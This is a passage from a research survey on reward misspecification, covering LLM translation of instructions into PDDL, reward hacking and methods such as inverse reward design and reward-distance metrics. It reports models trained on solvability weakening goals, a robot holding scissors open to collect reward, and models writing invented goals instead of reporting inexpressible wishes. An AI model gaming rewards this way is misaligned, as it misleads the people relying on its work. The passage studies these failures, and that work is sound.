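Some omissions are hard to spot even for a careful reader, because the instruction only implies the missing condition. In one of the logic problems, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. The formal version included the fact that each of the six types is a wild turkey, but left out the condition that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six. Tom's type could therefore no longer be deduced, even though each formal statement was faithful to a sentence in the text.

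In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such mistakes by adding a second language model as a critic. Their system accepts a problem file if it parses, fits the domain file, has a valid plan, and matches the instruction according to the critic. Otherwise the first model gets feedback and up to two more attempts.

They then compared the final files with reference files that the system had not seen. To match, a file had to have the same objects, initial facts, goal and metric as the reference, apart from names and order. For the Planetarium problems they could also use the equivalence test. Another set of 60 problems involved actions that take time or change quantities, such as a rover's energy, and each of these problems had a metric to optimise. These are the results when the models saw no worked example:

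| Problems | Model | Accepted | Equivalent to the reference | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Planetarium | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | No test | 0% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | No test | 6.7% |
| Time and quantities | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | No test | 25.0% |

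(Opus's perfect score on Planetarium suggests that the sample contained none of the faulty floor-tile texts.)

The paper's main results are for GPT-4.1-mini, and an appendix covers the two stronger models. On problems involving time and quantities, even the stronger models' files rarely matched the reference, although the system accepted nearly all of them. Giving GPT-4.1-mini a worked example from the same domain raised its acceptance rate on these problems to 73.3%, but only 6.7% of its files matched the reference.

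Although 93% of GPT-5.5's files for these problems failed to match the references, the share that were faithful could be much higher than the remaining 7%. Matching is the only test available for problems with time and quantities, and it is stricter than a test of equivalence. A file fails if it includes a harmless extra fact or leaves out one that the rest of the goal implies. On Planetarium, nearly a quarter of Opus's files failed to match the references, even though all of them were equivalent.

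Some of the mismatches are real errors, though. One instruction was for a rover to deliver soil data and "minimize the recharge counter". The critic accepted GPT-4.1-mini's file, which set the counter to zero but had no metric to make the planner minimize it.

Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Of the 12 files the critic had accepted, 9 were faithful. Of the 12 it had rejected, 8 were also faithful, so a rejection was weak evidence that a file was unfaithful. The critic rejected one of these 8 on the grounds that a crate couldn't be "clear" while resting on another crate, but in that domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top of it. Accepting all 24 files would have been right 17 times. The sample is small, and the critic was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model may do better. People are also poor at judging formal specifications, so human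 review wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

Repairs guided by a bad critic can also introduce errors into correct files. On 60 problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after the repairs.

### Wishes that the domain can't express

Benchmark texts describe tasks that somebody has already formalised, so a correct translation always exists in principle. Real users don't know what the domain file contains. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from colleagues at a company that uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The domains could express only 45 of the 90 goals.

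Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. When a goal couldn't be expressed, the correct response was to say so, but each model instead wrote a formal goal in two to four of these cases. Together, the six models made this mistake 18 times and wrongly refused an expressible goal 9 times.

A needless refusal costs the user some time, but an invented goal sends the planner off to do something else. One of the inexpressible wishes was to "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay", in a domain with no clock. A goal of owning 10,000 resources would look reasonable and lose the time limit. (Balyo and colleagues don't say which wishes the models got wrong.)

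The prompt already reduced the number of invented goals by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and telling the models to report such cases. An earlier version without examples of such reasons led to many more invented goals. A model that is simply asked for a PDDL goal, without being told it can refuse, will probably have a higher error rate than the models tested here.

The line between the two groups is also less clear than the scores suggest. Balyo and colleagues counted "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, but they asked the models for only a goal. Expressing "as fast as possible" also requires a metric, which is the part of the task that was missing from the rover file.

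### When the language model writes the actions

In the work described so far, the language model was given a correct domain file. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had the model write the actions too, from a short description that named them without giving their preconditions or effects. Many different files could be correct, so they ran each plan in a simulator with its own hidden rules. DeepSeek v4 Flash, the best model they tested, led to working plans for 95 of 106 problems. Two problems ended without a plan, and nine produced plans that failed in the simulator. Another language model translated the plans into the simulator's action names and made mistakes on about 2% of known good plans, so one or two of the nine failures may be translation errors.

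One task is to sort coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. DeepSeek's first version of the planning files let the robot pick up any ring on a peg, even one underneath another, so the planner put the yellow ring on top of the green one and then took the green one out from below. The files were valid and the goal was right, but the action model allowed a physically impossible move.

A separate reviewing model identified the problem from the instruction and the plan, without seeing the PDDL files. DeepSeek then added a rule that a peg can hold only one ring, and the new plan worked because there were five pegs and four rings. The rule is still wrong, since the instruction doesn't forbid stacking. With five misplaced rings on five pegs, the robot could only return each ring to the peg it came from, so the planner would report that the task was impossible. A working plan is therefore weak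 evidence that the action model will be right for the next problem.

Without the reviewer, only 73 plans worked and 28 failed in the simulator. This seems to conflict with Vaccarino and colleagues' finding that self-review does harm. One likely reason is that an impossible step is easier to notice in a plan than in a list of preconditions. The models and tasks also differed, and Laule and colleagues ran each setting only once, so this explanation is a guess.

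Reviewing the plan would probably reveal the missing condition in the blocks file, because the plan visibly stops too early. It would be less likely to reveal a missing metric, because a plan with needless recharging still delivers the soil data, and Laule and colleagues told the reviewer that plans didn't need to be optimal.

### Training a translator on solvability

Some researchers train language models to write PDDL by rewarding them whenever a planner can solve the result. This needs no human-written examples, but the reward is misspecified because a model can also earn it by writing an easier task than the one in the instruction. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this happens. They define semantic drift as the share of solvable files that don't match the instruction's meaning.

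| Method | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Semantic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Trained on solvability alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training a model on solvability alone produced more solvable files than prompting did, but fewer faithful ones. A developer who tracked only the planner's success rate would have seen an improvement. The most common fault in the trained model's unfaithful files was a weakened goal, at 38%.

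Zhang and colleagues' own method trains one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the planning files, predict whether the planner will solve them, and repair them using the planner's error messages. Wrong action rules were the main cause of the remaining unfaithful files, accounting for 47% of them.

It is unclear why this makes the files so much more faithful, since all three roles learn only from the planner's results and never from a correct translation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it works because the roles share about 95% of the model's parameters, which leaves less room for tricks that help only with writing. They prove a version of this under strong simplifying assumptions. Their results for the method without the predicting role are also hard to reconcile. In a blocks domain with disguised names, it solves nothing according to one table and 13% faithfully according to another. The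 rise in drift from training on solvability alone fits what is known about misspecified rewards, but the 6.4% figure needs replication.

### Rewards for robot hands

In robotics, language models also write numerical rewards, usually as short programs that add up several terms. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, studied 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. For a task with a pair of scissors, the language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The trained agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without completing the task. This plausible term gives reward at every step for a state that is easy to maintain, as did the grid-world rewards that led an agent to stand at the water forever.

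In another task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the language model based the reward on the pot's upward speed. That signal was so noisy that training collapsed. A planner doesn't learn by trial and error, so it would be less vulnerable to this problem than to the scissors loophole.

Yang and colleagues tried to identify misleading reward terms in advance. On 14 of the tasks, they trained agents with many different weightings of the terms and used the results to estimate which terms contribute to success. They gave the language model these estimates when it wrote rewards for the other six tasks. Agents trained on those rewards succeeded 87% of the time at lifting the pot and 92% of the time at a catching task. Without the estimates, success was close to zero on the hardest tasks, including lifting the pot.

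Those success rates don't measure how often an agent satisfied its reward without doing the task, because the failures also include agents that never learned to earn the reward. Separating the two kinds of failure requires comparing the reward an agent collected with an independent measure of success. Yang and colleagues' method also depends on such a measure, so somebody still has to define success correctly for each of the 14 training tasks.

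## Can a planner infer the intended reward from the written one?

A planner can treat its written reward as evidence about the intended one instead of taking it literally, whether a person or a language model wrote it. People choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it carries a lot of information about what they want in those situations and very little about what they want in others.

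*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind. It uses that and the written reward to estimate how likely each possible intended reward is, and it plans cautiously where the likely ones differ.

### What a written reward reveals

The method describes a trip $\xi$ by its features $\phi(\xi)$, such as minutes travelled and patients disturbed, and scores it by $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ gives each feature a weight. The designer has intended weights $w^*$ but writes $\tilde w$, with a design environment $\tilde M$ in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the trips the robot makes in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$. The model of the designer is

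$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it causes in $\tilde M$ scores well under their intended weights. The number $\beta$ measures how good they are at this, and at $\beta=0$ they write at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

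$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief. The normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so it measures how well the alternatives would have done.

Suppose the hospital staff write a reward for a building with two routes, a 4-minute corridor through a ward and a 6-minute path outside. They can set the weight on disturbances to 0 or 3, and they choose 3, which sends the robot outside. The robot's prior gives equal probability to intended weights of 0 and 5, and it uses $\beta=1$. The outside path has a reward of $-6$ under both intended weights, so the numerator is $e^{-6}$ for both and can't be used to tell them apart.

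The normaliser makes this inference possible. If the intended weight is 5, writing 0 would send the robot down the corridor at a cost of 9, so the staff write 3 with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-9})\approx 0.95$. If the intended weight is 0, the corridor would cost only 4, and the probability of writing 3 is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})\approx 0.12$. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or 89%, to the staff minding if patients are disturbed. If the staff had written 20 instead of 3, the robot would have taken the same path and reached the same conclusion.

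The normaliser takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the exponential for a random sample of rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over possible trips, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in the design environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

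### Lava, and planning for the worst

In the method's standard example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a planner that follows it literally drives the robot straight through.

Every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the fraction in the formula is the same for every weight, and the robot's belief about lava does not change from its prior. Similarly, if the hospital staff had written their reward for a building with no ward, the robot would still assign equal probability to the staff minding and not minding that it disturbs patients.

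Knowing this doesn't help a planner that maximises expected reward, because that is the same as planning with the average of the possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards $w_i$ from the posterior and plan for the worst of them:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi).$$

If the hospital robot assigns a one in five probability to the weight being 5 and the remaining probability to it being 0, the corridor has an expected cost of 4 + 1 = 5, which is lower than the path's. The corridor's worst-case cost is 9, so the cautious planner goes outside. The corridor is the better choice if the one in five estimate is sound. The argument for caution is that a robot's prior about something its designer never considered is seldom sound.

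Worst-case planning is also sensitive to constants added to a sampled reward, even though they change no preference under that reward. Suppose one sampled reward gives two actions 5 and 1 points, and another gives them 3 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 1, so the planner picks the first action. If we subtract the second action's score from both actions under each reward, the scores become 4 and 0 under one and −1 and 0 under the other. The worst cases are now −1 and 0, so the planner picks the second action. The planner therefore needs a fixed reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the average features from the design environment worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the design maps. Taking the worst case separately at every step also worked better than taking it once for a whole trip, because a single sampled reward then no longer has to give every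 terrain a low score.

### How well it worked

The test maps were 5% lava, and the experiment measured how often the robot drove into it. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it had two sensors that agreed on the design maps, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In both versions, the robot avoided the lava much more often than a literal planner did. In the two-sensor version, it headed for the target that both sensors agreed on.

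The harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets and then based the reward on its output. The classifier labelled some lava as target, which removed the information the robot would need to notice anything strange.

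These experiments involved no human designers, and the researchers picked the planner's settings in a preliminary comparison on the same kinds of map. The method also can't find an intended reward that is missing from the set it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those three numbers rewards dirt and penalises lava correctly.

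A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. It may even stay where it is. Suppose the outside path and the bridge are both closed, a delivery is worth 8, and the disturbance weight is either 0 or 5.

| Action | Value if the weight is 0 | Value if it is 5 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
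| Stay at the pharmacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The worst-case planner stays at the pharmacy, while a planner that minimises its largest possible regret takes the corridor, because it can lose at most 1 that way. In the experiments of *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies that minimised the largest regret did much better on the true reward than policies that maximised the worst value. Minimising the largest regret is therefore the better default for an uncertain planner, except where one of the possible losses is a disaster.

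*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also guards against many rewards. It trains an agent against all rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one, whereas inverse reward design relies on a description of the design environment to choose them.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A reward that works well in the design environment shows which behaviour is best there, but not how the others rank. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on her test list, a nonstop for $7, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. When the next list includes a cheap overnight flight, the program buys it.

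The method asks Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither but prefers the second, so the program learns that avoiding the night is worth more than $2 to her. The program looks for questions that Alice can answer confidently but whose answers it can't predict, so it doesn't waste questions on choices she finds arbitrary. In another version, she sets the weight of one feature while the program fixes the rest.

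Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on lists of 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. At first, the program learned more when designers chose from a very large set of rewards. After about five questions, small sets did better, because the program had already identified the best behaviour and still had to learn about other behaviours. Questions about simple linear rewards were enough to recover an intended reward that depended on combinations of features. But the simulated designers answered questions about large sets as accurately as questions about small ones, which real people probably wouldn't. Choosing between rewards also gives no information about lava if the map has none.

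### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward that works in every environment, but fixing it for one often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment. The robot multiplies the evidence from these rewards and plans with the average of the candidate rewards that remain likely.

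Suppose the staff write a disturbance weight of 20 for the building where the outside path takes 6 minutes, and a weight of 1 for a building where it takes 12 minutes and they would rather the robot went through the ward. Although these weights differ widely, an intended weight of 5 is consistent with both, because the first implies only that the intended weight is above 2, and the second only that it is below 8.

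Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 people with five grid worlds and on 60 people with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. On average, writing separate rewards took 51% less time than writing a single one, and the results had 70% less regret in new environments. In the grid worlds, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied inverse reward design to the single reward too, so the gain didn't come only from treating rewards as evidence.

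Follow-up studies tested when separate design helps. With five relevant features, it was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of them, and about equal when each contained two or all five. An environment with all five is as hard as the whole problem, so dividing the task doesn't help. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in all four cases.

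This is the best human evidence for any method in this family, but the participants only had to match a path that somebody else had chosen. The studies therefore measure how well people turn a known goal into numbers, and don't test cases where people forget part of what they want.

### Letting the robot choose the next test

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) deals more directly with cases the designer forgot. The designer writes a reward, and the robot proposes the environment it expects to reveal most about the intended reward. The designer then revises the reward to suit that environment, and the process repeats. The best proposals tend to be environments where the likely rewards call for different behaviour, and where the current reward may therefore fail.

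One experiment used a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. Rating each road's difficulty by how close the obstacles are to the car misses failures unrelated to crowding. For example, the robot proposed a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. With simulated designers, the robot's proposals reduced regret faster than random roads or the roads rated most difficult. The difficult roads tended to resemble one another, and earlier revisions of the reward had already fixed most of the problems they could reveal.

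Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own university then designed rewards over four rounds. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In some of the failures that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules because it narrowly missed an obstacle. A company that searches only for broken rules would overlook these failures.

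The robot can only propose roads that its simulator can generate. He and Dragan assume that the development environments cover nearly everything the car will meet, but if nobody has put floods into the simulator, the designer will never see a flooded road. The robot must also solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate road and possible reward, which is feasible for a toy car but slow for most real systems.

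### When the robot misjudges what people could have written

All these methods depend on a model of the designer, which can be wrong. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer can predict what the robot will do in the design environment, which isn't true of the staff who thought the robot couldn't open the ward doors. The method also needs a guess at which other rewards the designer could have written, because its normaliser sums over them.

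Suppose the staff set up the robot through a form that has no field for disturbances, so the weight on disturbances could only be 0. The 0 is then no evidence of what they want, but a robot that thinks they could have entered 3 will treat it as a choice. In the building with two routes, its belief that the staff mind patients being disturbed falls from 50% to 5%.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she notices only the flashy packet. A robot that thinks she also saw the cheap packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging. They tested five versions of the error on robots that learned from demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means that the error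 helped.

| Could the person pick the best option? | Options the robot thinks the person had | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The error was harmless on average when the person could pick the best option. Freedman and colleagues prove why this happens when the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. Mistaking set X for set Y then does exactly as much harm as mistaking Y for X does good, so the average effect is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. This average offers little reassurance in practice, because a particular robot makes its mistake in only one direction.

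The large regret in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The person has only bad routes available and picks the least bad one. If the robot assumes that she could have taken several better routes and leaves out the worse ones, it infers that she wanted a long trip through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes this reversal less likely. But that can also cause mistakes, as it did with the hospital form, where the robot assumed an option the staff didn't have. The averages are also a weak guide to how often real people's options would mislead a robot, because each version was tested only 24 times and the sets of options were randomly generated.

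### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot can avoid modelling the designer by treating every change to its surroundings as forbidden until somebody permits it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. In the linear program for occupancy frequencies, they set the frequency to zero for every state where a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If the program has a solution, the resulting policy changes nothing that the user might object to.

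That policy may be slow, so the robot asks about some of the unknown features. It needs to ask only about features it would change if it could. To find them, it plans as if everything unknown were allowed and notes which features the plan changes. It then forbids combinations of those features and plans again, until it finds no new ones. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The robot doesn't ask about another box and another door, because none of its plans change them.

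If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot picks the set of questions with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the hospital robot knows it is allowed to take the outside path, which takes 6 minutes, and it can ask one question. It could ask about the 4-minute corridor or about a 3-minute shortcut that would leave mud on the clinic floor. If it asks about the corridor, the worst outcome is that the corridor is off limits and the mud would have been fine, for a regret of 3 minutes. If it asks about the mud, the worst outcome is that the mud is unacceptable and the corridor would have been fine, for a regret of 2 minutes. The robot therefore asks about the mud.

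In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a grid, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search and ran much faster. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features, and shrank when the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

The guarantee of safety covers only the listed features. It also requires the robot to have a complete model of its effects and the user to understand every question and answer correctly. Permission can also be too broad, because a user who lets the robot open a door may still expect it to close the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues discuss adding such conditions, but each one adds to the combinations the robot has to plan for, and the number of plans can already grow exponentially with the number of relevant features.

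Sometimes the robot knows no permitted way to do the task, and staying still would change nothing but be useless. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore requires the robot to reach its goal and has it ask questions until it finds a permitted plan or can report that none exists. In one example, two routes share an obstacle that the user permits with probability 0.5, and each route also has its own obstacle that the user permits with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared obstacle first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes, while starting with the obstacle that the user is most likely to permit takes 2.24.

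### Penalising change by default

If the planner has nobody to ask, it can subtract a penalty from its reward for every large change it makes. Victoria Krakovna's slides on side effects (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list several such penalties. One of them, relative reachability, penalizes the planner for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, so breaking a vase brings a larger penalty than moving it.

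Any such penalty needs a baseline. If the planner compares the world with how it started, it also counts changes that other people make, so the robot can improve its score by stopping a nurse from waking a patient. If it compares the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, the baseline can be a catastrophe. For example, a car that did nothing on a winding road would crash. Designers can also get the penalty's weight wrong, and if it is too large, the robot will stay in the pharmacy. Krakovna's slides leave open whether measuring side effects is useful at all, since an agent might learn from people which ones to avoid.

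A robot's model may leave out some effects of its actions, such as the dirt from pushing a box across a rug. For these cases, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes that the robot learn from the user's feedback or that people rearrange the room.

### Repairing the reward and borrowing common sense

Inverse reward design needs a written reward that works well in at least one environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops this requirement. Its method keeps the written reward, however bad, and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, an agent optimises the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few demonstrations. If the person disagrees with the written reward, the method tends to lower the score of the behaviour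 they rejected rather than raise the score of the one they preferred. This assumes that most harmful errors give something too high a reward.

The tests used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues, and a small grid world. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It worked even with a random reference policy. But the agents were trained and did not plan, a program supplied the preferences, and each result averages only three runs. On the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for much longer made the simulated patients worse off.

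A language model could help inverse reward design handle features that are absent from the design environment. The robot's belief about such a feature is just its prior, and a language model's prior would at least include the fact that robots should avoid lava. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) argues that these models have learned many subtleties that hand-written rewards miss. Recent systems use that knowledge, but they start from demonstrations or instructions, whereas inverse reward design starts from a written reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which features matter for an instruction, so that a reward learned from demonstrations ignores the others. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues' *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes and revises reward programs until they explain an expert's behaviour, producing code that people can inspect.

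*Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) describes the system closest to a cautious planner with common sense. A robot gets an instruction such as "move carefully" and camera images of places that might matter, such as a wet floor or a queue. One model describes each image in words. A language model then judges whether each place is worth a detour and, for pairs of places, which one the robot should avoid more. An ordinary search algorithm uses the resulting ranking as its costs. For example, a robot with a full tray avoids the wet floor, and a noisy one avoids a person who is resting.

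Endo and colleagues built 1,350 problems set in a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital, and counted both needless detours and dangerous crossings. Their planner made far fewer needless detours than other planners based on language models. This is encouraging because excessive caution is the main weakness of the worst-case planner. But they defined the right answers themselves, so the test measures agreement with the common sense of three researchers, not of the people in the building.

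Like a ban on entering the ward, the ranking can't specify how long a detour the robot should accept to avoid a place. If avoiding the place ranks above keeping the route short, the robot will take a detour of any length, and if it ranks below, the robot won't accept even an extra minute.

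## Which tests compare a reward function with what people want?

A reward that a robot has inferred can still be wrong, so somebody has to compare it with what people want. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other is an unreliable test, because the size of the differences doesn't show whether the robot will act differently. For the hospital robot, doubling every reward changes the scores of the corridor, path and bridge from −9, −6 and −6.5 to −18, −12 and −13, but the robot behaves the same way. Disturbance weights of 1.9 and 2.1 give almost the same numbers but send it down different routes.

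Potential-based shaping also changes the rewards without changing the best policy. It gives each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the staff assign a potential of 4 to the states where the robot is at the bridge, whether the bridge is open or closed, and 0 to every other state. The robot gains 4 points when it reaches the bridge and loses them when it leaves, so crossing scores −7 instead of −3 and turning back scores −14 instead of −10. The route still averages 4 + ½(−7) + ½(−14) = −6.5. If the robot kept the 4 points when it left, the route would average −2.5 and the robot would choose it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged for any transition model.

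### A distance that ignores harmless changes

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores both scaling and shaping. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

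Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently at random, and $A$ is a random action. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by 4, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 4, so subtracting that average cancels the change. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

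The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric, so two different reward functions can have a distance of zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property ideal for identifying rewards that differ only in their numerical values.

If a planner optimises $R_B$ when the intended reward is $R_A$, EPIC limits its regret:

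$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ measures how large the intended reward's values are. $K$ is larger when the sample of transitions poorly covers what the best policies under the two rewards would do. On a grid with 100 states and 5 actions, $K$ can be 50,000 even if the sample is spread evenly over every combination. If all rewards are 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, regret cannot exceed 200, and the bound drops below 200 only at distances under 0.0000025. The closest learned reward in the paper's maze experiments had a distance of about 0.03.

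The distance predicted performance better in those experiments than the bound suggests. Agents trained on learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on rewards at 0.57 and 0.78 did far worse. The same was true when Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in the maze.

EPIC can also find differences between rewards that watching the robot would miss. In one small grid, two rewards lead to the same path past a cliff as long as every move works. If the ground is slippery, the best policy under one of them takes a detour to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

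The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a "mirage" reward that was correct everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert's runs, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random runs, which sometimes passed the spot. Agents trained on the mirage reward did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. A planner with a good model would probably find that spot at once, so a sample drawn only from competent behaviour is a poor choice for testing a planner's reward.

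### Distances that depend on the transition model

EPIC's random pairs of states include jumps that no robot can make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned from data can give such a jump almost any value, because the data contain nothing like it. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a transition model $T$ to choose more realistic states for the standard form:

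$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Now $S'$ is a state that the model predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is one that it predicts after $s'$. DARD then converts the correlation to a distance as EPIC does.

In a task with a simulated arm, agents trained on one learned reward scored 82 on the true reward, and agents trained on another scored 33. The second reward was slightly closer to the true reward when measured with EPIC, but the first was closer when measured with DARD. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any bound on regret. They also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring states have nearly equal rewards, which is common when a robot's time steps are very short.

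A wrong transition model can make this test unreliable. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a model learned from it may never predict one. DARD may then treat two rewards as equivalent even if only one penalises collisions, unless the sample of transitions contains collisions. Checking a planner's reward with the planner's own model is therefore risky, because the test would miss the same outcomes as the planner. Model errors can also make two rewards look different when they differ only on impossible transitions, but no model error can separate rewards that are equivalent on all transitions, possible or not.

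Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances with stronger guarantees. (The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison.) One member of the family starts with any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

This is how much better it is to take $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Dividing by the overall size of these numbers removes the scale, and the distance is

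$$d(R_1,R_2)=\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

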